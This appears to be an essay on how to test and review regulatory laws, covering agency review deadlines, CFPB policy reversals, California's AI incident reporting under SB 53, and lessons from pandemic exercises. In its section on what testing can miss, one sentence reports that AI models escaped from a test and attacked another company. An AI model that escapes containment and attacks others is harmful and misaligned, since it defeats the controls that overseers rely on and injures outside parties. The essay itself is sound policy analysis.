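An agency can open reviews and never finish them. Tracking every review opened in a given year shows how many end in a reasoned decision by the deadline. The average length of closed reviews can hide the unfinished ones. If six of ten reviews close after 80 days and four are still open after 400, the average is 80 days, even though the agency has failed to decide 40 percent of its cases. Withdrawn applications need a separate count, because a firm may withdraw when it expects to lose, as ErisX did with its football contracts.

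**Positions change without new facts.** A reviewer can list each change in the agency's view of what the law covers and note whether the agency cited new evidence, a court ruling, a new statute or only a new reading of the existing law. The reviewer can then compare the dates with changes of leadership. The CFPB took three positions on wage advances between 2020 and 2025 while the definition of credit stayed the same. A new reading may correct an old mistake, so one reversal proves little. Several reversals in a row, each soon after a new director arrives, suggest that the statute leaves the question to whoever holds the office.

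AI regulators should also record how they first learn of each incident. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents. If a summary lists almost none for a year in which newspapers described several, the reporting threshold is too high or companies are not complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, has already said it is "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." Staffing may limit enforcement in the EU, where The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that received the new powers in August.

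### What the test can miss

The people who run the test may share the drafters' blind spots. The three events above also make the method look better than it is, because hindsight makes it easy to choose cases that expose a gap. A tester in 2025 might have imagined a model that helped build a biological weapon, which SB 53 covers, and concluded that the law worked.

Testers may also think of the right case and dismiss it. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. Two years later, models escaped from a test and attacked another company. Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill and so is not a neutral judge, believes it would have covered the incident.

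Changing facts one at a time helps with the first problem because it relies less on imagination. Outsiders help too, particularly security researchers and lawyers whose job is to find a way around the text. For the second problem, testers should keep cases that seem unlikely. They can record how likely they think each one is and still answer the six questions.

Governments have more experience with pandemic exercises, and one of Britain's shows that an exercise can reveal missing legal powers even when it imagines the wrong danger. In 2016, Exercise Cygnus rehearsed the country's response to a severe flu outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for "the wrong pandemic", because planners had concentrated on influenza. But after the exercise, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which they later used as a basis for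 the Coronavirus Act 2020.

A gap found in an exercise may still go unfixed. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, also about influenza, and found that its legal authority to lead the response was inadequate, and Covid-19 arrived within months.

Legislative reviews of laws already in force have a similar record. In 2014 a House of Lords committee examined Britain's Mental Capacity Act and found that its safeguards for people confined in care homes and hospitals were "not fit for purpose." Parliament passed a replacement in 2019, but in 2023 the government postponed putting it into effect. A legislature that orders a review of an AI law should therefore also guarantee a vote on any amendment the reviewers propose and require the government to answer each finding by a fixed date.
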